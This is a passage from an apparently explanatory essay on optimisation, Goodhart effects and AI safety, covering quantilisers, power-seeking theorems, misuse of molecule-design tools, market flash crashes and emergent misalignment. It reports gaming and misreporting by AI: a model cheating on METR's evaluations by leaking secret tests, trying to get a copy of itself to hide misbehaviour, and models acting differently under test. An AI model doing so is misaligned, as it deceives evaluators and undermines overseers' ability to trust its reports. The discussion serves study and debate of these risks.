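Raising K much above ln M therefore gains little and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range ln M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports only about twice the KL divergence and about 40% more gain. The formula fitted the experiments closely, although ln M without the square root fitted almost as well. If the result holds for real human preferences, developers would need vastly more ratings before they could optimise a flawed proxy much harder without exploiting its errors.

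### Reward hacking in stronger models

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The reasoning models that edited the chess file to beat Stockfish were reward hacking. In June 2026, evaluators found so much reward hacking in one model that they could not say how capable it was.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code describing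 the expected answer.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Sol's estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. METR believes Sol is not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test results and the general trend. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's documentation for Sol acknowledges that the model cheats.

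METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, as we would expect if better search finds more loopholes. But METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, and companies train their models differently, so one model's record does not establish a trend. Sol's cheating still shows that the problem has persisted even as models have become much more capable.

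METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A future model that cheated much less would worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

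### From bad answers to catastrophe

A model that cheats on a software test wastes its users' time. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when the same mechanism would cause a catastrophe. They consider an agent with a fixed proxy goal that ranks outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. A robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, but an extremely capable robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the world into something nobody would want. In their model, catastrophe requires competence, and random or simple behaviour is safe.

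Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy goal is to reduce the number of power cuts and have the software pass simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes lead to fewer power cuts but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

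The designers could fix this loophole once they knew about it, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues express this as a minimum amount of information that a safe proxy must contain about what people want:

I ≥ D / p

I is that information in bits. D grows with the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. The number p appears because designers don't know in advance which safe outcomes will be achievable, so they have to supply a long list of alternatives.

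If D is 20 bits and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, which is easy to achieve. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The conclusion depends on these guesses and on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others. Real preferences have more structure, since a single rule such as "never disable the protective equipment" covers an enormous number of outcomes.

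They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however tightly a proxy's information is limited, some proxy within that limit does better than acting without information when it is optimised at the right level of pressure. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that level.

### The case for a limit on general models

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose models. Their argument has six premises:

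1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because networks are finite, data are incomplete and training does not find the best possible weights.
2. The objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can write down everything that people want.
3. If the gap between the proxy and the true goal has heavy enough tails, strong optimisation becomes useless or harmful.
4. Nobody can find the point where this begins in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal.
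5. Optimising general-purpose agents hard favours those that preserve themselves, gain resources and resist correction.
6. Losing control of such agents would be irreversible, so developers can't afford to find the point by passing it.

Maier and colleagues suggest that developers could set the limit by stopping training early or by restricting a model's capacity so that further optimisation is impossible.

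The first premise is true, but little follows from it, since every spam filter makes mistakes without endangering anyone. Two of the three sources of error in the premise, finite networks and imperfect training, also make a model worse at optimising the proxy. Limiting a model's capacity or stopping its training early would increase both kinds of error.

The third premise relies on theorems about particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose models, because a proxy leaves so many things unconstrained. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores, which is some evidence against this, but the scores come from small reward models and don't measure the gap directly.

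A critic could also accept the fourth premise but reject the conclusion. Developers may not need to know the breaking point in advance if they can collect fresh human judgements during training and stop when true quality begins to fall. That would work for padded or flattering answers, but not for a model that behaves well only while people are checking, or for a first failure that can't be undone. The sixth premise therefore matters a great deal here.

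The fifth premise inherits the dispute over instrumental convergence, including Thorstad's doubt that training would produce agents that seek power at any cost.

Maier and colleagues' argument supports setting a limit, but they do not say at what level. Without knowing where the breaking point is, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit is below it.

The first four premises also apply to narrow systems. An agent trained to play a boat-racing video game learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Hard optimisation of a flawed goal made it useless for racing, but it could do nothing outside the game. Only the fifth premise separates general agents from narrow ones, and it would also apply to a narrow system whose domain included its operators or its own computer.

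### Why "good enough" can still be extreme

Instead of limiting training, developers could try to build a system that doesn't push its goal to the maximum. The AI safety reference site Arbital calls this mild optimisation. In the example from its page *Mild optimization*, someone asks an advanced AI of this kind to paint one car pink, and it paints the car and stops.

A goal with a limit doesn't achieve this by itself. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add no utility, but the AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with a 0.999 chance. Painting spare cars, guarding them and checking the paint again all raise the probability a little, so an agent that maximises expected utility would keep going for as long as any such step remained.

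A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above some threshold, such as any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. It doesn't have to choose an extreme plan, but it can, because converting a continent into car factories would pass the threshold, and so would building a second AI that maximises the chance of a pink car. For a programmer or a machine, adding a step that takes the highest-scoring option may be as easy as adding one that takes any good option.

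The theorem on heavy tails also applies to some satisficers. Kwa and colleagues point out that selecting everything above a threshold can represent a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the threshold is high, most of those actions pass because of an error, so the satisficer gets almost no true value even though it does not maximise.

Adding a penalty for side effects doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent that tries as hard as possible to reduce its measured impact is still a strong optimiser and may find a flaw in the measure. Arbital therefore treats mildness and low impact as separate requirements that would work best together.

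### Quantilisers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise form of mildness called a quantiliser. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, summarises the idea in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The designers start with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. The quantiliser then picks at random from the top fraction q of this distribution, as ranked by the proxy goal.

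Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Actions in the best fraction become 1/q times as likely and all others get probability zero, apart from an action on the boundary, which falls in between. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy ignores, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. The quantiliser's expected harm is

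Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

If a quantiliser picks from the top fraction q of actions, as ranked by the proxy, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, it does at most 100 times as much expected harm as ordinary behaviour. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's actions is. It reaches that limit when all the disastrous actions are in the top 1% of the proxy's ranking.

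This bound holds whatever errors the proxy contains, because it doesn't depend on the scores. A limit on KL divergence is much weaker. The model that produced million-point errors once in 100,000 answers had made them 10 million times as likely while hardly changing its KL divergence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely, or once in 10 billion answers. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is about log₂(100), or 6.6 bits.

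According to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the quantiliser's guarantee requires a limit on how much the proxy can underestimate an action's value. Without that limit, large unmeasured benefits from some ordinary actions could offset large unmeasured harms from others. The base distribution would then look harmless on average, but the quantiliser might select only the harmful actions.

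Carey also ran experiments in three simple games with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its proxy goal rewarded leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers based on human play scored higher on the true goal than the reinforcement learning agents in all three games. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did clearly better than plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated a true quantiliser, so they could fall short of the guarantee.

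Even a perfect quantiliser depends on its base distribution for safety. If one ordinary action in a thousand is disastrous, the bound for q = 0.01 allows up to one in ten of the quantiliser's actions to be disastrous. The base distribution must also contain actions good enough for the job. The best 1% of what people ordinarily do may include a competent business plan, but probably not a cure for a disease that nobody can treat.

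Repeated choices weaken the guarantee very quickly. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, and ordinary behaviour would produce all five in a row once in 10^12 attempts. If the quantiliser chooses each step separately with q = 0.01, each step can become 100 times as likely, so the whole sequence can become 100^5, or 10 billion, times as likely and occur once in a hundred attempts. Designers can avoid this by applying the quantiliser once to whole plans. The total harm is then at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour, but the system makes only one choice from the best 1% of plans, which may give it a much smaller advantage over people.

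A quantiliser is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser, as long as building one is rare in the base distribution. It might not be rare in a base drawn from the work of programmers, who often start optimisation software. It is also unclear how to make a quantiliser out of a large neural network, and training one is an open problem according to one reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. A quantiliser may also lose to a rival that searches harder, which gives its owners a reason to lower q.

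### Power-seeking without maximising

Many arguments for instrumental convergence assume an agent that picks the best option. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that the tendency to seek power is much more general. If so, satisficers, quantilisers and other weak optimisers may also have it.

Suppose an agent can shut down, make tea or make coffee, and must stay on to make either drink. Its designers give the three outcomes the values 1, 2 and 3 in one of six possible orders. Shutdown has the highest value in two of those orders, so an agent that maximises value stays on in the other four. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also stays on in four of the six, and one that picks at random stays on two-thirds of the time. All three usually stay on because two of the three outcomes require it, not because they value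 power.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the values above, can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. They show that, for most parameter settings, a retargetable rule tends to choose from the larger set. They describe this as a tendency to seek power, because staying active usually leaves more outcomes open. The related chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers rules ranging from perfect optimisation to random choice, including choices an agent learns from experience.

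"Most settings" here means most possible parameters, and counting those doesn't show which ones training would produce. Developers don't choose goals at random. If they train an assistant to accept shutdown, whether it does so depends on how reliably that training works, which a count of all possible goals doesn't measure. For the result to hold, the set of outcomes that need the agent to stay active must also be larger, in a sense that matches the rule's parameter. The result excludes rules that ignore the parameter, such as one that always shuts down.

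The theorem also doesn't show that seeking power leads to disempowering humanity, a gap that Thorstad points out. But it removes one reason for reassurance, because it shows that most of an agent's possible goals can favour keeping options open even if the agent isn't a maximiser.

The base distribution also limits how far a quantiliser can be retargeted. If one in a million actions in the base distribution resists shutdown, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will resist at most once in 10,000 times, whatever its goal. Developers could also retarget Stockfish to play for draws or even quick defeats, but its targets would still be sets of chess positions.

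## How narrow systems can cause large-scale harm

Stockfish is safe partly because nobody can do much harm with a good chess move. Other narrow systems produce outputs with larger effects outside their domain, such as a design for a molecule or an order to sell shares. These systems can do great damage without planning anything themselves, either because a person uses them to carry out a harmful plan or because they act faster than people can correct them.

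### A person with a narrow tool

A narrow system's model may leave out operators, hardware and money, but the person using it knows about all of these. People can plan for months, recruit others and hide what they are doing, and someone who wants to cause mass harm may lack only one skill. If a narrow system supplies that skill, its narrowness protects nobody, because the person and the system together make a general optimiser that pursues the person's goal.

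Transformer applies this argument to an expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon. Its other examples include GPT-4o, whose flattery may have played a part in several suicides, but this one fits less well because GPT-4o is a general model.

How much a tool adds depends on what the person lacks. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the others. An expert has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first four steps but only a 1% chance at the fifth. A novice has a 10% chance at each step. A narrow tool raises anyone's chance at the fifth step to 90%, while a mediocre general assistant raises any chance below 20% to 20%.

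| Chance that the whole plan succeeds | No help | Narrow tool | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.66% | 59% | 13% |
| Novice | 0.001% | 0.009% | 0.032% |

With these invented numbers, the expert gains more from the narrow tool and the novice gains more from the general assistant. The total risk also depends on how many people of each kind try. With a thousand novices for every expert, the narrow tool adds about 0.66 successes and the general assistant adds about 0.43. With ten thousand novices for every expert, the general assistant adds more, about 3.2 successes compared with about 1.4 for the narrow tool. A general assistant good enough to give anyone a 90% chance at every step would give both the expert and the novice a 59% chance of success, the same chance the expert has with the narrow tool.

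### Tools that design molecules and proteins

Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues demonstrated part of this argument in 2022. Urbina and Ekins work at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. Its software proposes molecules and scores them, normally penalising those it predicts to be toxic. For a talk at a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the team reversed the penalty so that the software favoured toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, many of which the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

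The software had not malfunctioned. Urbina said the exercise differed from the company's ordinary work only in what the team asked for. A narrow optimiser that is easy to retarget is useful to anyone who controls its target, and here the new target lay within its existing domain.

The team did not make or test any of the molecules, and decided on ethical grounds not to narrow down the list. Predicted toxicity is a proxy for actual toxicity, so some of the highest scores may be errors. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that such software could still speed up the process.

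At a later stage, when someone orders DNA, the companies that make it use screening software to flag orders that match known hazards. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI design tools could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that the software would miss. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they generated more than 75,000 variants, and thousands got past the software.

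The team then worked with the industry on a fix. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. It also notes that the variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how well the proteins would work. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks it will be harder to recognise dangerous proteins that do not yet exist and so are not on any list.

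Both studies concern designs. The *Science* study also shows that a defence against a narrow tool can be separate from the tool, because anyone who designs a protein still has to get the DNA for it, and a supplier can refuse to provide it.

### General models in a real laboratory

Someone with a design still has to carry out the laboratory work. General models might help with that, because they can answer questions about every stage. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

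About half the participants could use only ordinary internet resources. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Neither group received any instruction apart from safety training and a session on using language models.

The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that gap fell just short of statistical significance.

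Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But its members considered AI less useful as the weeks went by, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

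Given the trial's results, those models probably don't benefit novices by a very large amount, at least within eight weeks. The same may not be true of current models, which are far more capable than those of mid-2025. The trial is also weak evidence about experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic offers the less restricted Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations. This precaution doesn't measure the risk, but it suggests that the company thinks the model could help someone do serious harm.

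No study here compares the two kinds of system directly. The studies of design tools involved no weapons work in a laboratory, and the laboratory trial tested only language models. The most likely pattern, shown in the table above, is that design tools mostly extend what skilled and well-equipped people could attempt, while general models mostly reduce what less skilled people need to know. The two risks also add to each other, because a general agent that can operate a computer can run a design tool for someone who doesn't know how.

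Misuse of a narrow system can also be harder to detect and stop. A company that runs a large general model on its own servers can monitor its users and cut them off. The toxic-molecule software ran on an ordinary computer, and nobody outside the company using it would have noticed. Ekins and his colleagues suggested that developers of such tools vet their users and offer the tools only through an online service that limits requests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such rules would be premature until someone shows that the technology makes weapons easier to build.

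### Two accidents in fast markets

Narrow systems can also do large-scale harm without anyone intending it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%.

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), starts its account with a large trader who used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program adjusted its pace so that its sales made up 9% of all trading, regardless of price.

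Much of the trading volume that afternoon came from fast automated traders who bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, so high volume did not mean that there were plenty of buyers, as it usually does. The program sold faster as volume rose, even though buyers who wanted to keep the contracts were becoming scarce. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Over the same period, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, and those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000.

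At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and prices began to recover. The program kept selling into the rising market for about six more minutes.

Other explanations of the crash attribute it partly to deliberate manipulation. The journalist Kevin Drum (2010) found the regulators' explanation less comforting, because regulators can police manipulation, at least in theory, whereas a market that one large order can wreck is not very stable.

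The accident at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, was more clearly a case of broken software. According to the SEC (2013), Knight moved some code in 2005, which broke one function of its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the market. Nobody was supposed to use the function, but Knight left it in place. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some incoming orders triggered the broken function. The router then failed to register when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

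In 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system sent more than 4 million orders to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded over 397 million shares and was left with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted holdings. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that this brought the firm close to bankruptcy, and City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) notes that Knight later became part of KCG Holdings.

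Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those coming in, a check that could have caught the fault at once. Before the market opened, its systems had also sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

Both programs were weak optimisers in range and effort, since they followed fixed rules and did little or no searching. They still did the damage they did because they acted fast and could commit so much money before anyone stepped in.

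### Why the losses stopped

Both accidents ended within an hour, but only partly because the systems were narrow. In 2010 a pause built into the market let the exchange stop trading regardless of what the program or its owner did. Financial losses are also easier to contain than most other losses. When Knight bought shares at bad prices, the sellers gained from its losses, and nothing physical was destroyed. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled many of the trades made at the most extreme prices.

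Narrowness also helped because neither program could respond to an attempt to stop it. After the five-second pause, the selling program kept applying the same rule. A capable general agent with orders to sell everything that afternoon might have looked for another market or tried to get around the pause.

An exchange can pause trading and cancel trades afterwards, but many harms, such as epidemics, can't be paused or reversed in this way. A narrow system that contributed to an epidemic would not resist being switched off, but by then switching it off would do little to contain the disease. Being able to switch off a system is a much weaker protection when the damage it starts spreads by itself or can't be undone.

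### Steering towards what people can measure

The 2010 crash involved many programs, most of which did what their owners wanted. In *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a much slower process with the same feature. In his first example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, because the result is easy to measure. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder to improve this way, since no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Similarly, police can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes they prevent.

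Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap by making measurable goals much easier to pursue. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. At first, people would correct these problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated to correct without more automation, which would also pursue something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. People would lose the ability to influence where their society was heading, and they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

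The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that narrow systems could bring this about. A system can't easily learn by trial and error whether a certain kind of extortion leads to arrest, because the arrest might come months later. Hiding a police force's failures from people trying to expose them takes planning, and a system that could do it would no longer be narrow. Ngo also thought the pressure to hand over control would be weaker than Christiano supposed. Large companies have cash to spare, governments can punish them, and millions of optimisers with different simple goals might mostly cancel out. He also pointed out that search engines optimise for measurable targets and still give people much better access to information.

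Ngo used Facebook's news feed as a test case. He thought it pushed society weakly towards political polarisation but was not an agent, and he suggested that more systems like it would not matter much for the very long-term future. Christiano replied that the feed doesn't steer society towards polarisation in any meaningful sense, just as a toaster doesn't steer the world towards more toast. He argued that polarisation is a side effect of the feed, and that improving the feed wouldn't necessarily produce more of it. Christiano was concerned about steering that becomes stronger as the technology improves.

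He thought that A/B testing came closer to this. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows users one of two versions of something and keeps the one that scores better. If both versions were equally likely beforehand, each test applies at most one bit of selection, measured by KL divergence, but a thousand successive tests can apply up to a thousand bits. With more users and longer trials, the process would steer towards whatever the company was selecting for. But Christiano agreed that such methods could affect the very long-term future only if systems learned to pursue their goals over much longer periods than they trained on.

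The two disagreed about how likely that is. Ngo argued that increasing one's wealth over 100 minutes is a very different task from increasing it over a year, so a goal learned on the shorter task may not carry over to the longer one in any recognisable form. Christiano agreed that the tasks differ, but said that the shorter one is almost useless, so developers will push systems to work over longer periods. He also said that he had never meant his argument to be specifically about narrow or non-agentic systems. Ngo then no longer fully endorsed this part of his critique.

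Neither side had data, so the exchange mainly helps show where they disagree. A feed trained only to win the next click may do ordinary social harm, but harm that people can't recover from seems to require something that pursues a goal for years and adapts when people object. That could be a general AI system, or a company that runs narrow tests for a decade and keeps changing what it tests. In the second case, the company supplies the persistence and general reasoning, much as a malicious expert does for a design tool.

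### The cases by kind of harm

The 2010 crash was more a combined effect than an accident, because the selling program worked as designed and the collapse came from its interaction with other traders. Knight's router was briefly out of control in the everyday sense, but it did not meet the earlier definition of loss of control, because staff could have shut it down as soon as they understood the problem.

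| Kind of harm | Cases | Did narrowness limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | None of the incidents | Yes; neither trading program could resist being stopped |
| Misuse | Toxic molecules and altered proteins, both as demonstrations | Hardly, because a person can supply everything else; laboratory work and DNA screening are the main obstacles |
| Accident | Knight Capital | It kept the router from evading a shutdown, but did not limit how much the firm lost before one |
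| Combined effects | The 2010 crash; Christiano's scenario | Not in the crash; in Christiano's scenario it may, unless institutions supply the long-term planning |

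## Why general systems are hard to make safe, and how generality can help

The order count that could have caught Knight Capital's fault was easy to design because the router had one task and it was clear what doing it correctly meant. A general system has many tasks, so its makers can't check its behaviour against a single standard like this. But it may detect harm that an order router can't represent.

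### Trials and operating conditions

Safety engineers argue from evidence that a machine is safe enough under stated operating conditions, not everywhere. They set out this argument in a document called a safety case. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, say that every safety case should describe the operating conditions. For autonomous systems, this description also guides data collection, testing and deployment.

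Testers can use statistics when a system's operating conditions are stated. If the system passes about 3/p independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p. This is the earlier learning bound with only one hypothesis. A system that failed at rate p would pass n trials in a row with probability about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

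Like that bound, the rule holds only if the trials resemble actual use. Suppose one use in a thousand is of a kind the testers never tried and the system always fails at. The system could pass 30 million trials, or any larger number of the same kind, and still fail once in every thousand uses, which is ten times the rate the testers had set out to rule out.

Software is especially prone to this. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware parts break at random, whereas software failures are systematic and come from the design. A faulty program fails whenever circumstances trigger the fault, so its failure rate depends on how often those circumstances arise in use.

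Testers can find out which roads and weather a self-driving car will operate in. Khlaaf notes that a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in bad weather. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Makers of general models usually state no such limits on use, which leaves so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that Khlaaf calls evaluating the models' safety "intractable".

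Her remedy is to assess each intended use separately, describing the application, the people who use it or are affected by it, its inputs and outputs, and what it could damage. But if a model has a hundred uses and each needs 30,000 trials, its testers need 3 million trials, and they have to start again when customers find another use. Attackers also look for inputs that make a system fail, and a random sample of ordinary requests doesn't represent those inputs.

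The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres extend the objection to the whole project of building artificial general intelligence. They argue in a 2024 paper that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard methods, but that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", according to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. According to Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". They add that because the datasets behind these systems are so large, their makers are less likely to document or understand them. Much of the paper traces the wish to build general AI back to the eugenics movement. The argument about testing doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so one can accept it and still reject that history.

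However, the argument doesn't distinguish between testing a general model for everything, which nobody can do, and testing it for a particular danger, which is possible. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests couldn't show that the models were safe, but they gave the companies a reason to act. The main limitation of such tests is that somebody has to think of the danger first.

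Models that can tell a test from real use are also harder to check, because they may behave differently in a test even when the testers copy ordinary requests exactly. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected for this reason. Generality makes it easier for a system to recognise a test, but it isn't necessary. Ofria's self-copying programs, which had no model of anything, also evolved to behave differently under test.

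### What makers of a narrow tool have to find out

Suppose a police force wants a tool that estimates whether a person will reoffend. Its makers must decide what counts as reoffending, collect past cases with known outcomes, and measure how often the tool is wrong. They can then compare its error rates across ethnic groups and check which facts about a person most affect the score. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that this work makes the main safety questions answerable, whether or not the makers think of it as safety work.

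With a general model, an officer can get a written assessment of the same person by typing a request, without anyone having to define a correct answer or collect past cases. The policing study concludes that safety used to be part of building a tool and is now optional. It also argues that the expense of narrow tools protected the public, because forces introduced few enough of them for regulators and auditors to keep up. A new use of a general model only requires writing a prompt.

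Police guidance often relies on human review to catch mistakes. According to the study, this can work for a risk score, since an officer adds information that the tool lacks and doesn't have to repeat its calculation. But a reviewer can find an omission in a summary of a long case file only by reading the file, which is the work the force wanted the summary to avoid. Keeping general models to unimportant tasks is also hard, because a routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

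This argument is about how people build the two kinds of tool, and it comes from a preprint that other researchers have not yet reviewed. The preprint doesn't compare how much harm each kind has done, and it concedes that narrow tools have also failed in criminal justice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a well-known example from medicine. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but did much worse in hospitals. Its task was about as narrow as a medical task can be, but its makers still failed to anticipate the conditions in which it would be used.

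Khlaaf would assess each use of a general model, but according to the policing study, any tool built on a general model counts as general, even if it is packaged for a single use. The study's rule seems too strict for the complaint-sorting model described earlier, which returns only the name of a department. The owner can collect complaints with known answers and count the model's errors, exactly as for a purpose-built classifier.

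The rule makes more sense when the output is free text, because people may not agree on what counts as a correct answer. Even automatic checks can miss a lot. The study cites an experiment by Rein (2025) in which code written by general models often passed its tests but was still unfit for use.

### Changes that spread

Test results apply to the version of a system that was tested, and developers keep adjusting their models. Training a general model for one task can change its behaviour on seemingly unrelated tasks. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues first reported the best-known demonstration of this in 2025.

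Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the team set out to study whether models know how they behave. They fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The examples didn't contain words like "risk", but the resulting model took more risks and described its approach to decisions as "bold". The researchers then trained models on code with security holes.

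According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time. It also gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers recommended violence, and one said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two of the researchers' controls. In one, they trained a model on secure code. In the other, they used the same insecure code but changed the requests to say it was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced the effect. The second control is more informative because it shows that the insecure code alone was not enough. The model's behaviour elsewhere changed only when the request gave no good reason for the security holes.

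Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of explanation. The first is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, which the fine-tuning strengthens. The second is that the model responds to the intentions that the examples imply. The third is that the effect comes from properties of the training process.

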